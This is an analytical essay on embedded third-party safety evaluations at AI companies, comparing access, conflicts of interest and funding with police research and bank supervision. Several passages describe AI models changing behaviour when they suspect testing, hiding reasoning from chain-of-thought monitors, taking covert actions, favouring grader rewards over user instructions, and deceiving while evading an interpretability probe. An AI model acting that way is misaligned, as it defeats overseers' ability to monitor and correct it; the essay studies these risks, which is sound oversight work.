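| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site team for six weeks from early December | A handful, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI; Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
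| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers who help to monitor and debug training | The internal workings of models, studied on Goodfire's own platform | Material from training runs | OpenAI |

The words "selected" and "relevant" in OpenAI's terms matter because someone has to decide what they cover. This matters less for METR, whose first assessment covers one training run. Within that run, METR can choose where to look and can search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, so its access fits its narrow question fairly well. Apollo has a much wider question, about training, testing and internal use together, so any narrowing of its access weakens its conclusions more. Transluce is in between. It can judge the alignment tests that OpenAI shows it, but if OpenAI shows it the better ones, a favourable verdict will not apply to the rest.

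### The dispute over employee-level access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics of the November pilots focused on what employees can do that assessors cannot. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. It seemed to her that only two of the four organisations were properly allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

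OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to further employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the pilots as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. An assessor could still have a powerful unreleased model to test and no way of hearing that another team is worried about it. The limit on speaking to employees matters a great deal in an inspection, because an employee with a concern may not want the company to know about the conversation.

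The dispute sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke's statement mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He also said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

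Nightingale sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, and too little for Apollo to assess the claims it was there to examine.

The November terms already fell short of Altman's pledge. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has now gone back on those terms too. In them, OpenAI promised Apollo multiple models and checkpoints, along with monitoring systems, for the first stage of its work. The offer is narrower than that, if Meinke has described it correctly. Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests that OpenAI plans to widen it later. That would be reasonable in a long project, but in a four-month one it leaves less time for the later parts. The two sides were still negotiating in early December. Apollo would have been in a stronger position if the agreement had named the models and records before its staff arrived.

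### Security reasons for limiting access

Companies have good reasons not to give evaluators full access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get round those filters, and that a leak would pass this knowledge to attackers. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can help an outsider work out its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This concern is plausible, since METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

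Evaluators also guard against leaks. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can check the work. According to EconoTimes, the Financial Times reported in December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for nation states. Giving more people access to such systems gives those hackers more people to target.

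These dangers justify some restrictions better than others. Embedded evaluators work on company devices in company offices, where the company can stop them from copying files and record what they open. That removes much of the reason for withholding a document entirely, although evaluators can still remember what they read. Slack is a harder case, because it holds private messages about pay, health and personal disputes as well as discussions of safety. A company could reasonably keep evaluators out of the private conversations and let them into the channels where researchers discuss training and incidents.

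Charnock and colleagues also mention a common security rule called least privilege, under which people get only the information their job requires. It works well for an accountant who needs the same ledgers every year but badly for an investigator, who often finds out which document matters only after reading another one. An evaluator who must justify each request in advance will mostly see what the company already knew was relevant.

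## How working side by side affects researchers and those they study

People may behave better when a researcher is watching, and a researcher who spends months with the same people may come to see things as they do. Both effects can make a report too favourable, but the first should weaken over time and the second should grow stronger. Officers get used to an observer and relax, so a long stay reveals more of their ordinary behaviour, but it also gives the observer longer to make friends and absorb the officers' assumptions.

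### Misconduct in front of observers

In the summer of 1966, 36 observers rode with police officers in Boston, Chicago and Washington, D.C., for seven weeks, mostly in high-crime precincts. The sociologists Black and Reiss described the study in *Patterns of Behavior in Police and Citizen Transactions*, a report to a presidential commission on law enforcement, and Reiss based his book *Police and the Public* (1971) on the same study. The observers recorded more than 5,000 incidents. Reiss counted 37 cases in which officers used force improperly, against 44 people. In 15 of those cases the officers arrested nobody, so a researcher working from arrest records would have missed them.

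Reiss thought officers assaulted citizens in front of an observer because people caught up in a tense situation can't control their behaviour for the observer's benefit. The researchers had also told officers that the study was mainly about how citizens treated the police, so officers who believed this had less reason to be careful. Evaluators inside an AI company can't hide their purpose in this way, because everyone there knows what they have come to assess.

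Officers also used improper force in front of observers in a 1977 study, and a later reanalysis found 23 such cases in its 5,688 encounters. Neither study can show how much misconduct the observers prevented, because neither included comparable encounters without an observer. The counts do show that some officers misbehave even when watched, and the true rate was probably higher.

The criminologist Richard Spano looked for observer effects in data from the Project on Policing Neighborhoods, whose observers rode with officers in Indianapolis and St Petersburg, Florida, in the 1990s. He had no data from unobserved shifts, so he compared observed encounters with one another. In a 2003 article he reported evidence that decisions to arrest varied with concerns about safety and with the observer's sex. An observer can therefore change how officers work without making them more law-abiding, for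 example by giving them a passenger to protect. But such comparisons can't detect a change that every observer causes equally.

Maurice Punch's experience in Amsterdam is more worrying for anyone who relies on long acquaintance. Punch spent much of the 1970s studying officers who patrolled the city's red-light district, and described their work in *Policing the Inner City* (1979). The officers were friendly and let him see a great deal, but a corruption scandal then revealed serious misconduct that they had not let him see. He went back to investigate it and published *Conduct Unbecoming* in 1985.

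Officers could hide taking bribes more easily than they could hide beatings. A beating often starts in anger, wherever the officer happens to be, but an officer can put off taking a bribe until the researcher has gone home. Most of what an evaluator might want to uncover in an AI company resembles bribery in this respect. Managers who decide to leave a bad test result out of a briefing, for example, have time to think about who is in the room. Reiss's findings are therefore weak grounds for expecting an AI company's staff to forget that evaluators are present.

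Old records avoid part of this problem. Staff who know that evaluators read their messages can move a sensitive discussion to a phone call, but they can't change what they wrote before anyone had mentioned embedding, unless they tamper with the archive. Messages and training logs from before September 2026 would therefore be especially useful.

AI models may also change their behaviour when they suspect a test. Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI in which awareness of evaluation and oversight affected what models did. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raises the further problem that a model might learn to recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

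### Why some police researchers want to be closer

Hartmann and colleagues argue that distance does not make research more honest. They say an outsider may never fully understand a problem, because officers can steer the outsider away from it. In their view, critical distance comes from how researchers analyse their material, which takes deliberate effort for insiders and outsiders alike.

Their first argument is that researchers need the trust of the people they study. Permission from senior officers doesn't secure that trust and can even damage it, since those under study may suspect the researcher of spying for management. Hestehave, one of the four, had to negotiate informal access daily and sometimes hourly, and officers could withdraw it after a small mistake. A researcher who visits twice a year has little chance of earning this kind of access.

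Closeness also helps a researcher understand what officers say and do. Much police work is not described in written procedures, and an interview answer can mean something different to people who know the station's internal politics. An embedded researcher can ask a trusted colleague whether an interpretation makes sense.

Finally, insiders may ask more useful questions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers have produced many studies of whether patrolling crime hotspots works, but few of how to get officers to do it. Police forces often officially adopt a recommended method but carry on as before. A researcher who sees only the official programme could evaluate a method that officers hardly used.

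One of their stories shows what an outsider can miss. Hartmann was advising local police chiefs on troubled young people in a deprived area, and wanted the police to share the lead with other public agencies. She told the chiefs that one stick is easy to break but a bundle is hard. After the meeting, she overheard one chief tell another that he agreed with her and that the police should separate the youngsters to make them weaker. A consultant who left right after the same talk would have thought it had succeeded.

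AI evaluators also benefit from being able to question companies closely. In 2025, Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model whose training penalises certain reasoning may learn to hide it. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. This is good evidence for letting knowledgeable outsiders ask follow-up questions, but weaker evidence for giving them a desk at the company, because METR did this work without one.

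### Criticism that stays inside

The same four Danish researchers also describe the drawbacks of working closely with the police. Their superiors locked some of their research reports in drawers. Influential officers came to expect sharp criticism from them in confidential settings, but not in public. The researchers warn that those who expose an organisation bluntly are seldom welcomed back, and that other researchers may lose access as well.

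Hartmann and colleagues treat these facts mainly as reasons for tact, and call the ideal embedded researcher a "critical friend". Tact makes sense for an adviser, because a police chief who hears in private that a patrol strategy is failing can change it, while a humiliated chief may refuse to. But outsiders may be unable to tell a tactful adviser from a captured one, since neither criticises the force in public.

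Officers may also test a researcher's loyalty. Hartmann and colleagues cite the fieldwork of Jennifer Hunt, who had to show officers, among other things, that she could tolerate lying and corruption. A researcher who passes such a test sees more misconduct, but she has also shown the officers that she will put up with it, so reporting it afterwards would feel like a betrayal even if she had promised nothing.

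These are serious grounds for suspicion, but they don't show that embedded researchers usually soften their criticism. Hartmann and colleagues note that civilians who worked for the police or government have often written very critical studies. Those studies show only that closeness didn't stop those particular researchers from criticizing, and nobody can count the studies that friendly researchers toned down.

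Criticism that evaluators give a company privately may not reach the public. Before METR published its 2025 review, Anthropic revised its risk report to address many of METR's objections. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so more of the original ones were removed than the totals suggest.

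Most of this was probably improvement, since a company that fixes a bad argument deserves a milder review of the new one. But readers of the milder review might conclude that the company had reasoned well from the start, without help. METR sensibly addressed this by publishing both sets of numbers. It also disclosed that a few of its staff had commented informally on even earlier drafts, which raises the separate problem of evaluators judging work they helped shape.

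### What happened to resident bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he promised to embed evaluators. Government examiners have worked inside the largest American banks for years. If those examiners still became too deferential despite having legal powers that METR lacks, such powers alone would not protect an evaluator's judgement.

There is some evidence that bank supervisors grew too close to the banks they oversaw. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described an institution that deferred too much to the banks and whose employees were afraid to speak up. One employee told him they had seen a bank begin to capture an examiner within three weeks.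 Staff also watered down findings to reach consensus.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra as an examiner in October 2011, partly in response to this kind of criticism, and assigned her to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published parts of the recordings in 2014.

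The New York Fed denied her account and said it had dismissed her for her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit, ruling that the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover the kind of guidance at issue, which left the factual dispute unresolved. The recordings show some examiners being strikingly cautious with Goldman, but they can't establish whether her bosses had a good reason to dismiss her.

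Beim's evidence is also limited because it comes from interviews at a single institution, after a disaster that had given everyone there a reason to look for failings. His report makes a good case that resident examiners can become deferential, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Amodei's comparison is therefore less reassuring than he presumably intended. In both cases, much of the trouble came from inside the Fed, where colleagues and managers discouraged confrontation. An AI evaluator could have the same problem even without pressure from the AI company. A METR employee in Anthropic's office who finds something alarming still has to persuade managers at METR, who also have to think about the next assessment.

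METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it publishes its reasoning. American law keeps most bank examination findings confidential, so outsiders cannot see when an examiner has gone easy on a bank. Outside researchers can read METR's reasoning and object if its conclusions are weaker than the evidence warrants, although this helps least when the important evidence is secret.

### Friends, shared offices and future jobs

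METR's staff could get to know people at AI companies without working inside Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Constellation says on The Impact Job's *All Employers* that its Berkeley centre hosts over 200 people a week from nonprofits, universities, industry and government. Participants in its programmes have gone on to safety jobs at METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others.

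Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if accounting rules applied to it. Some METR staff may have no such ties, and METR could give them the work on Anthropic. But because the field is small, an evaluator who knew nobody at the company might also know little about its models.

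Shared assumptions may threaten an evaluator's independence more than friendship does. People who learned about AI risk in the same place can agree on which risks are worth testing even if they dislike each other. If METR agrees with Anthropic that a risk is low, that is some evidence, but weaker than the same conclusion from someone trained elsewhere. An evaluator could reduce the problem by adding someone from another field, such as aviation safety, to the team and by asking colleagues who have never met the company's staff to review the draft.

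Financial ties are easier to regulate than friendships. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and anyone can understand that rule and check whether METR follows it. A rule against having friends at Anthropic would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce. Disclosing friendships is about the best an evaluator can do, but readers learn little from the phrase "strong social ties" unless METR also reports whether the people with those ties worked on the review.

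An evaluator who hopes to work for the host company has a reason to be agreeable, and AI companies and evaluation organizations hire from the same small pool of people. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which require people to wait before moving between two roles that could conflict. A 2004 US law similarly bars senior bank examiners for one year from taking a job at a bank they recently examined.

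Such a rule works by making the reward distant and less certain. An evaluator may still value the hope of a job offer in a year's time, but one who will be looking for work next month has much less to gain from pleasing the host. However, some good researchers may refuse to become evaluators if the rule shuts them out of the leading companies for a long time.

Rules for individuals can also fail to cover ties between organisations. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. If a host bought its evaluator, all the evaluator's staff would work for the host. Goodfire's refusal was a good sign of its independence, but a contract ruling out a purchase for a fixed period would not have depended on Goodfire's goodwill.

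Someone other than the host company should also judge assessors' conflicts of interest. OpenAI, which screens Transluce's embedded staff, has a strong reason to look for ties to Anthropic, but much less reason to object to an assessor who wants to work at OpenAI.

### Whether employees will speak freely

An evaluator who works in a company's office still depends on employees to explain what the documents leave out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

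The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the dismissals as proof of the danger of letting AI companies police themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he was likely to side with the researchers.

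Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules allowed. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Most of them know no more about the facts than the public does, and they have seen OpenAI dismiss a colleague who says he was fired for his contact with an evaluator. As a result, a cautious employee will say less to the next evaluator.

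Suppose 50 employees worked on a model and five of them know about a serious problem. An evaluator who picks ten employees at random has a 69% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If everyone answers honestly, that is also the chance of learning about the problem. If fear makes each of the five only half as likely to mention it, the chance drops to about 42%. The evaluator would have to interview many more people to offset this drop, and would not know that anything was missing.

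METR's experience at Anthropic in 2025 was much more limited than this. METR wanted to check the company's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR privately contact them and other employees for one-to-one conversations. This was a good design because employees who did not know the official answers could not simply repeat them. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, which offers only limited reassurance.

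Employees have some protection on paper. OpenAI has a policy that prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns, and it recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. That right does not by itself cover conversations with embedded evaluators such as METR or Apollo, which are not government agencies. AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, warns that internal policies create no legally enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that standard American employment contracts usually leave management free to dismiss people.

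AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others in which people who had raised concerns internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't mean that 90% of people who raise concerns internally suffer retaliation. Most employees probably complain to their own company first, so they would make up most of the cases even if going to the government were just as risky.

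The simplest improvement would be for the company to tell staff in writing, before evaluators arrive, what they may discuss and that they won't be punished for discussing it. OpenAI's list of approved employees does part of this for Apollo's pilot, since people on the list know they may talk. But if the list is short, managers can easily guess who raised a problem. Private interviews with a larger group would protect employees better, especially if the evaluator chose whom to invite. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it could use a tip to decide which records to ask for.

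## Evaluating a programme one helped to build

If an embedded researcher helps design a police programme and then evaluates it, a bad result counts against the researcher as well as the police. Criminologists have argued for two decades about how much this double role inflates results. The same question now applies to at least two of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026.

### Anthony Braga in Boston

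Shootings in Boston had more than doubled, from 162 in 2000 to 377 in 2006, when Edward Davis became police commissioner. Davis made Braga his chief policy adviser because he knew the department well and, above all, Braga writes, because Davis trusted him.

Braga's first big project was a programme called Safe Street Teams, which put a sergeant and six officers on foot or bicycle patrol in each of 13 violent areas. He helped to design it, mapped the areas, helped to train the officers and attended the regular meetings where commanders reviewed progress. In 2009 he helped the department to win a federal grant to evaluate the programme. His team then estimated that it had cut violent crime by 17%, compared with similar places that had no Safe Street Team.

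Braga also added research findings to Commissioner Davis's speeches and gave interviews explaining why the police had chosen their strategies and how they seemed to be working. When other academics asked for police data, he advised Davis on whether their projects were sound and useful. Davis made the final decision, but an outsider who wanted to check Braga's results might have needed data from a department that took Braga's advice on such requests.

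Braga thought he had stayed objective for two reasons. He had invited outside colleagues to help design and carry out every evaluation, and being involved from the start had put him in a better position to run rigorous ones. The second reason is plausible, because Davis had launched Safe Street Teams with little thought of evaluation. The researchers had to find comparison areas afterwards, and someone who knew how commanders had picked the 13 areas could do that better than a stranger. But researchers who pick comparison areas once the crime figures are in can also make choices that make the programme look more effective than it was. The outside colleagues were a weaker safeguard than they sound, because two of them, David Hureau and Andrew Papachristos, were independent of the police but not of Braga, who was their colleague at Harvard and their co-author on the evaluation.

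Braga did give officers unwelcome answers. When several captains blamed a headquarters unit for errors in their crime figures, he found that supervisors in the captains' own districts needed to check reports more closely. This is evidence of candour, though he had not helped to build the reporting system.

In *Exploring the Nature and Success of an Embedded Criminologist Partnership*, Frisch (2015) pointed out that every existing account of the embedded criminologist's role came from someone who had held it. She interviewed everyone involved in a one-year partnership at an American state corrections agency. All sides considered it a success, though she warned that it had begun in ideal circumstances. Even a partnership that satisfies everyone involved can produce evaluations that are too favourable.

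### Operation Ceasefire

Braga had already played this double role in the 1990s. He joined the Boston Gun Project in late 1994 as a Harvard researcher, working with David Kennedy and Anne Piehl. They worked with police and youth workers and traced much of the city's youth violence to feuds among a small number of gang members. The group then designed Operation Ceasefire, in which officials told gangs directly that further shootings would bring a concentrated response from every agency, and offered help to members who wanted to change.

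Braga, Kennedy and Piehl published an evaluation with Elin Waring in 2001. Youth homicides had fallen by 63% after the operation began in 1996, from an average of 3.5 a month to 1.3. However, youth homicide was then falling in much of the United States. The researchers compared Boston with other cities and found that few had seen such a sudden drop at the same time.

Richard Rosenfeld, Robert Fornango and Eric Baumer re-examined the claim in 2005, using data from the 95 largest American cities and adjusting for local conditions that affect violence. Youth gun homicide had fallen faster in Boston than was typical, but there were too few deaths to rule out chance. Their analysis weakened the case for Ceasefire without refuting it. The designers' 63% is the whole fall in Boston, while Rosenfeld and his colleagues tried to isolate the part that other cities did not share. Because the two teams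 measured different things, the 2005 analysis does not show that the designers were biased.

Boston dropped Ceasefire in 2000 and revived it in 2007, with Braga again both in the working group and among the evaluators. The first target, a gang called the Lucerne Street Doggz, was involved in an average of 33.5 shootings a year in 2006 and 2007 and 4.3 a year from 2008 to 2010, a fall of 87%. But the police had picked the gang because it was the most violent in the city, and a gang picked at its worst will often calm down anyway. Braga's team could have reported only the 87% fall, which would have flattered the programme. Instead, it compared all 19 targeted gangs with similar gangs that the police had not targeted, and estimated that the programme cut shootings by 31%.

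### The "cynical view" and its rival

Single cases like these cannot show whether developers tend to exaggerate. In 2005, Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan looked for a pattern across many studies. They reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses, which pool findings from separate studies, and 12 of these had checked whether the evaluator's role mattered. In 11 of the 12, programmes looked more effective when the evaluator was influential or involved in running them. Petrosino and Soydan then analysed 300 randomised trials of programmes for individual offenders. On average, developers who tested their own programmes reported large effects, while outside evaluators found none.

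*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap in education research.

In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner set out two explanations for the favourable results developers report when they evaluate their own programmes. On the "cynical" view, developers have money, reputation or beliefs at stake, and this biases their research in the programme's favour. On the "high-fidelity" view, the results are real, because programmes work better when the people who invented them make sure staff deliver them properly. Eisner claimed only that the evidence could not rule out a substantial bias, and acknowledged that many independent evaluators had confirmed developers' findings.

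To see why the two are so hard to tell apart, suppose a programme cuts reoffending by 20 percentage points among offenders who complete it and has no effect on the rest.

| Explanation | Who runs the trial | Offenders who complete the programme | True fall in reoffending | Published fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better delivery | Developer | 75% | 15 points | 15 points |
| Better delivery | Outsider | 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
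| Biased analysis | Developer | 50% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Biased analysis | Outsider | 50% | 10 points | 10 points |

The published results would show 15 points for developers and 10 for outsiders whether the gap came from biased analysis or from good delivery by developers. More trials would measure the gap more precisely but not explain it. An outsider could learn more by reanalysing the developer's raw data, because the result would fall to 10 points if biased analysis caused the gap and stay at 15 if good delivery did. That check would miss any bias in how the developer collected the data.

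Even if the high-fidelity view is entirely right, a police force that adopts the programme without its inventor should expect a result closer to 10 points than to the developer's 15.

### Sherman and Strang's reply

In *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, Sherman and Strang (2009) argued that Eisner had looked for bias in only one direction. They argued that outsiders can have motives too, such as the attention they get for debunking a popular programme. Developers might also get better results because they choose places that they expect to run a programme well, rather than because of bias or their own help.

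Their main evidence came from 12 randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet their victims to discuss the crime and how to repair the harm. Sherman and Strang had designed all 12. They analysed the four Canberra trials themselves, and independent researchers analysed the seven in Britain and the one in Indianapolis. The table gives the average difference in reconvictions over two years, divided by the usual spread between individuals. A negative number means fewer reconvictions after a conference. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

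| Who analysed the trials | Trials | Offenders | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman and Strang | 4 | 1,408 | 0.00 | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| Independent researchers | 8 | 1,510 | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |

Here it was the outsiders who found that the programme worked. But the gap between the two averages could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 0.4. Sherman and Strang acknowledge that the sites also differed in ways unrelated to the analysts. For example, Canberra's police leadership kept changing, and delivery was more stable elsewhere. Eisner had not said that developers always report better results than outsiders, so one exception does not contradict his argument.

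The history of these trials reveals more than the averages do. In Canberra, Sherman told officers that he was the independent evaluator. Yet he and Strang had trained the whole police department in how to run the trials, and when officers began to refer fewer cases, Sherman and Strang worked with them to improve delivery. In Britain the government made the two choose between developing the programme and evaluating it. They chose to develop it, and Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University became the evaluator. Years later the government asked Sherman and Strang to comment on her draft report. Sherman objected that she had measured whether people reoffended rather than how often, and suggested an analysis that pooled reconvictions from all seven trials. Shapland added this analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions, although none of the seven trials had a statistically significant result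 on its own.

Sherman's suggestion was reasonable, because counting offences uses more information than counting offenders. But he had helped develop the programme and made the suggestion after seeing a draft, and it produced the most favourable result in an independent report. Shapland could have protected herself by preregistering the analysis, which means publicly filing the plan before seeing any results. Researchers inside Washington's city government later did this for a trial of police body cameras.

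The published reports included almost none of this history, so someone sorting studies into "developer" and "independent" would probably have put some of them in the wrong group. If such mistakes are random, they make a real difference between the groups look smaller. They therefore can't easily explain the large gap that Petrosino and Soydan found, though they could help hide a real difference in a smaller study.

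Sherman and Strang also give a good reason not to exclude developers altogether. They knew the programme best, and they found its worst result by comparing white and Aboriginal offenders in Canberra. They made the comparison because they had theoretical grounds to expect a difference. Arrests of Aboriginal offenders assigned to conferences rose by more than 300%, with no such rise among those sent to court. None of the independent evaluators reported running a similar test by race.

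Sherman and Strang's example of bias against success is less convincing. In the 1970s, an experiment in Kansas City varied police patrols across 15 areas, and its evaluators concluded that patrols made no difference to crime. Sherman and Strang note that robbery had changed substantially, but that the experiment was too small to show this statistically. A later trial in 110 crime hotspots, which Sherman helped to run, found that patrols did reduce crime. The Kansas City evaluators may have mistaken weak evidence of an effect for evidence of no effect, and they could have made that mistake without being hostile to the police.

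### Testing the question on police programmes

Brandon Welsh, Braga and Meghan Hollis-Peel published the most direct test for policing in 2012. They collected 42 evaluations of four strategies, including hotspot patrols and the approach used in Ceasefire, and recorded how much each evaluator had helped to design the strategy, monitor its delivery and solve problems. The average effect was 0.17, and it was not larger when the evaluator had been more involved. They concluded that the evidence did not support the cynical view.

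This result should lower estimates of bias in police research, but only somewhat, because a sample of 42 studies could easily miss a moderate bias. The researchers also measured how involved evaluators were rather than what they stood to lose, so an outsider who gave practical advice for a month might score higher than someone who invented the programme but stayed away.

The result also counts against the rival view, because if involved evaluators improved delivery, their programmes should have looked more effective. Involvement may push the results in opposite directions. Braga says it helped him to run more rigorous evaluations, and in criminology more rigorous designs tend to produce smaller estimated effects. That could offset any increase from better delivery, bias or both.

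Braga was also judging a question about his own career. At least two of the reviews from which the team drew its studies included the 2001 Ceasefire evaluation. His co-authors and the journal's reviewers provided some check, but a team with no evaluations in the sample could have answered the question more convincingly.

Based on these studies, developers' evaluations probably report better results on average than outsiders' do in crime prevention as a whole, but it remains unclear how much of the gap is bias. The British trials suggest a practical way to address this. Sherman and Strang kept their role in delivering the programme, while someone else made the final judgement on whether it had worked.

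### Goodfire's role at OpenAI

Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire has the job most like Braga's, because it will help debug the training runs it studies. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

Both reactions make sense. Goodfire can help OpenAI a great deal without being independent, as long as nobody treats its publications as an independent verdict. OpenAI makes that mistake more likely by listing Goodfire with the other three as organisations that will "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards. "Technical partner" would be a more accurate description.

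Debugging also creates a problem that police programmes mostly don't have. Suppose Goodfire finds that a certain pattern appears inside a model when it deceives people, and OpenAI changes the training until the pattern disappears. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them without producing the pattern. Goodfire can't tell which by running the same tool again, however honest its researchers are. Someone needs to test the model with a method that OpenAI did not use to fix it.

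### Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI

Apollo's position is less clear-cut. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming. The training taught models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. The two organisations reported that covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests, but warned that some of the improvement might have come from models recognising they were being tested.

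Apollo Research says its new pilot builds on that work. If OpenAI trained its current models with a version of the 2025 method, any attempted subversion Apollo found would suggest that the method's effects had not lasted or generalised. Apollo would then be reporting a weakness in a method it had helped to present as promising.

In 2025, however, Apollo mainly attacked the method, so it has much less to defend than if it had invented it. Its joint work with OpenAI has also produced unwelcome findings, for instance that models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to reward over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Apollo's public criticism of its pilot also shows that the earlier collaboration had not silenced it. Still, Apollo can more easily start a dispute over access than one over its own past research.

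The greater risk may be that OpenAI now knows Apollo's methods well. A company that has used an evaluator's tests to improve its training can end up with models that do well on those tests in particular. Apollo can reduce this risk with tests OpenAI has never seen.

### When helping should rule out judging

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and draws on independent auditing. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from designing the financial systems of public companies whose accounts they audit, because they would be checking their own work.

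AI evaluators could adopt a narrower version of the rule, under which they would not give the public verdict on a safeguard if its failure would count against their own earlier work. This would stop Goodfire from certifying a training run it had debugged, but not from assessing another company's model. Apollo could examine OpenAI's records of internal use, but someone else would have to judge any training method Apollo had helped develop. An evaluator who had only pointed out a fault could still check whether the company had fixed it, since a failed repair would not embarrass the evaluator.

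That last exception matters for safety because if reporting a problem disqualified evaluators from later work, they would have a reason to keep quiet about problems they could help to solve. Cases are harder when a company asks how to fix the fault, because the people who found it are often best placed to answer. An evaluator should answer if the danger is serious, and then let someone else judge whether the fix worked.

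A complete ban on double roles would lose too much expertise. Few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, and many of those have already worked with the leading companies. METR, for example, recently helped OpenAI to stress-test its monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of it. Newcomers without such ties would need time to learn what METR and Apollo already know, and might miss the kind of harm that Sherman and Strang knew to look for in Canberra.

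Splitting the work within an assessment would cost less. Apollo's specialists could explain where the 2025 training was most likely to fail, and researchers from Transluce, which will already be inside OpenAI reviewing its alignment tests, could design the new tests and write up the results. OpenAI would have to let the two teams share confidential material. Apollo could also publish the changes it had suggested to OpenAI and note which ones the company had adopted, so readers could see where Apollo was judging its own advice.

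## Who pays for the evaluation

An evaluator who did not help build a safeguard may still need the host's money. A host can exploit this by paying for a false result, but money can also distort the evidence when everyone is honest. Funders decide which studies to fund and which evaluators to rehire, and an evaluator who wants more work may interpret a doubtful result too favorably.

### How money can change a finding

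A police force might pay for a study of whether a patrol strategy reduces burglary but have no budget for one on how officers treat the people they search. Even if the burglary study were flawless, the public would learn only what the force wanted to know. Hartmann and colleagues describe something similar in Nordic policing, where managers under pressure to save money favour research that promises quick, measurable improvements. The researchers worry that subtler questions about police work go unstudied.

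Rehiring can also distort the evidence. Suppose 100 companies each have a model of debatable safety, which half of all evaluators would pass and half would fail. In the first year, each company picks an evaluator at random, and 50 companies get a favourable report. After each year, companies keep evaluators who passed their models and replace those who failed them with others picked at random. In the second year 75 companies get a favourable report, and in the third about 88 do, although no evaluator has lied or changed their mind.

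Payment gives an evaluator another reason to interpret ambiguous results in the company's favor. METR published the full range of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but an evaluator hoping for another contract might have found plausible reasons to put the number that best suited the company in the summary.

How strong these pressures are depends on what the evaluator stands to lose:

| Form of support | What an evaluator could lose | Example |
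|---|---|---|
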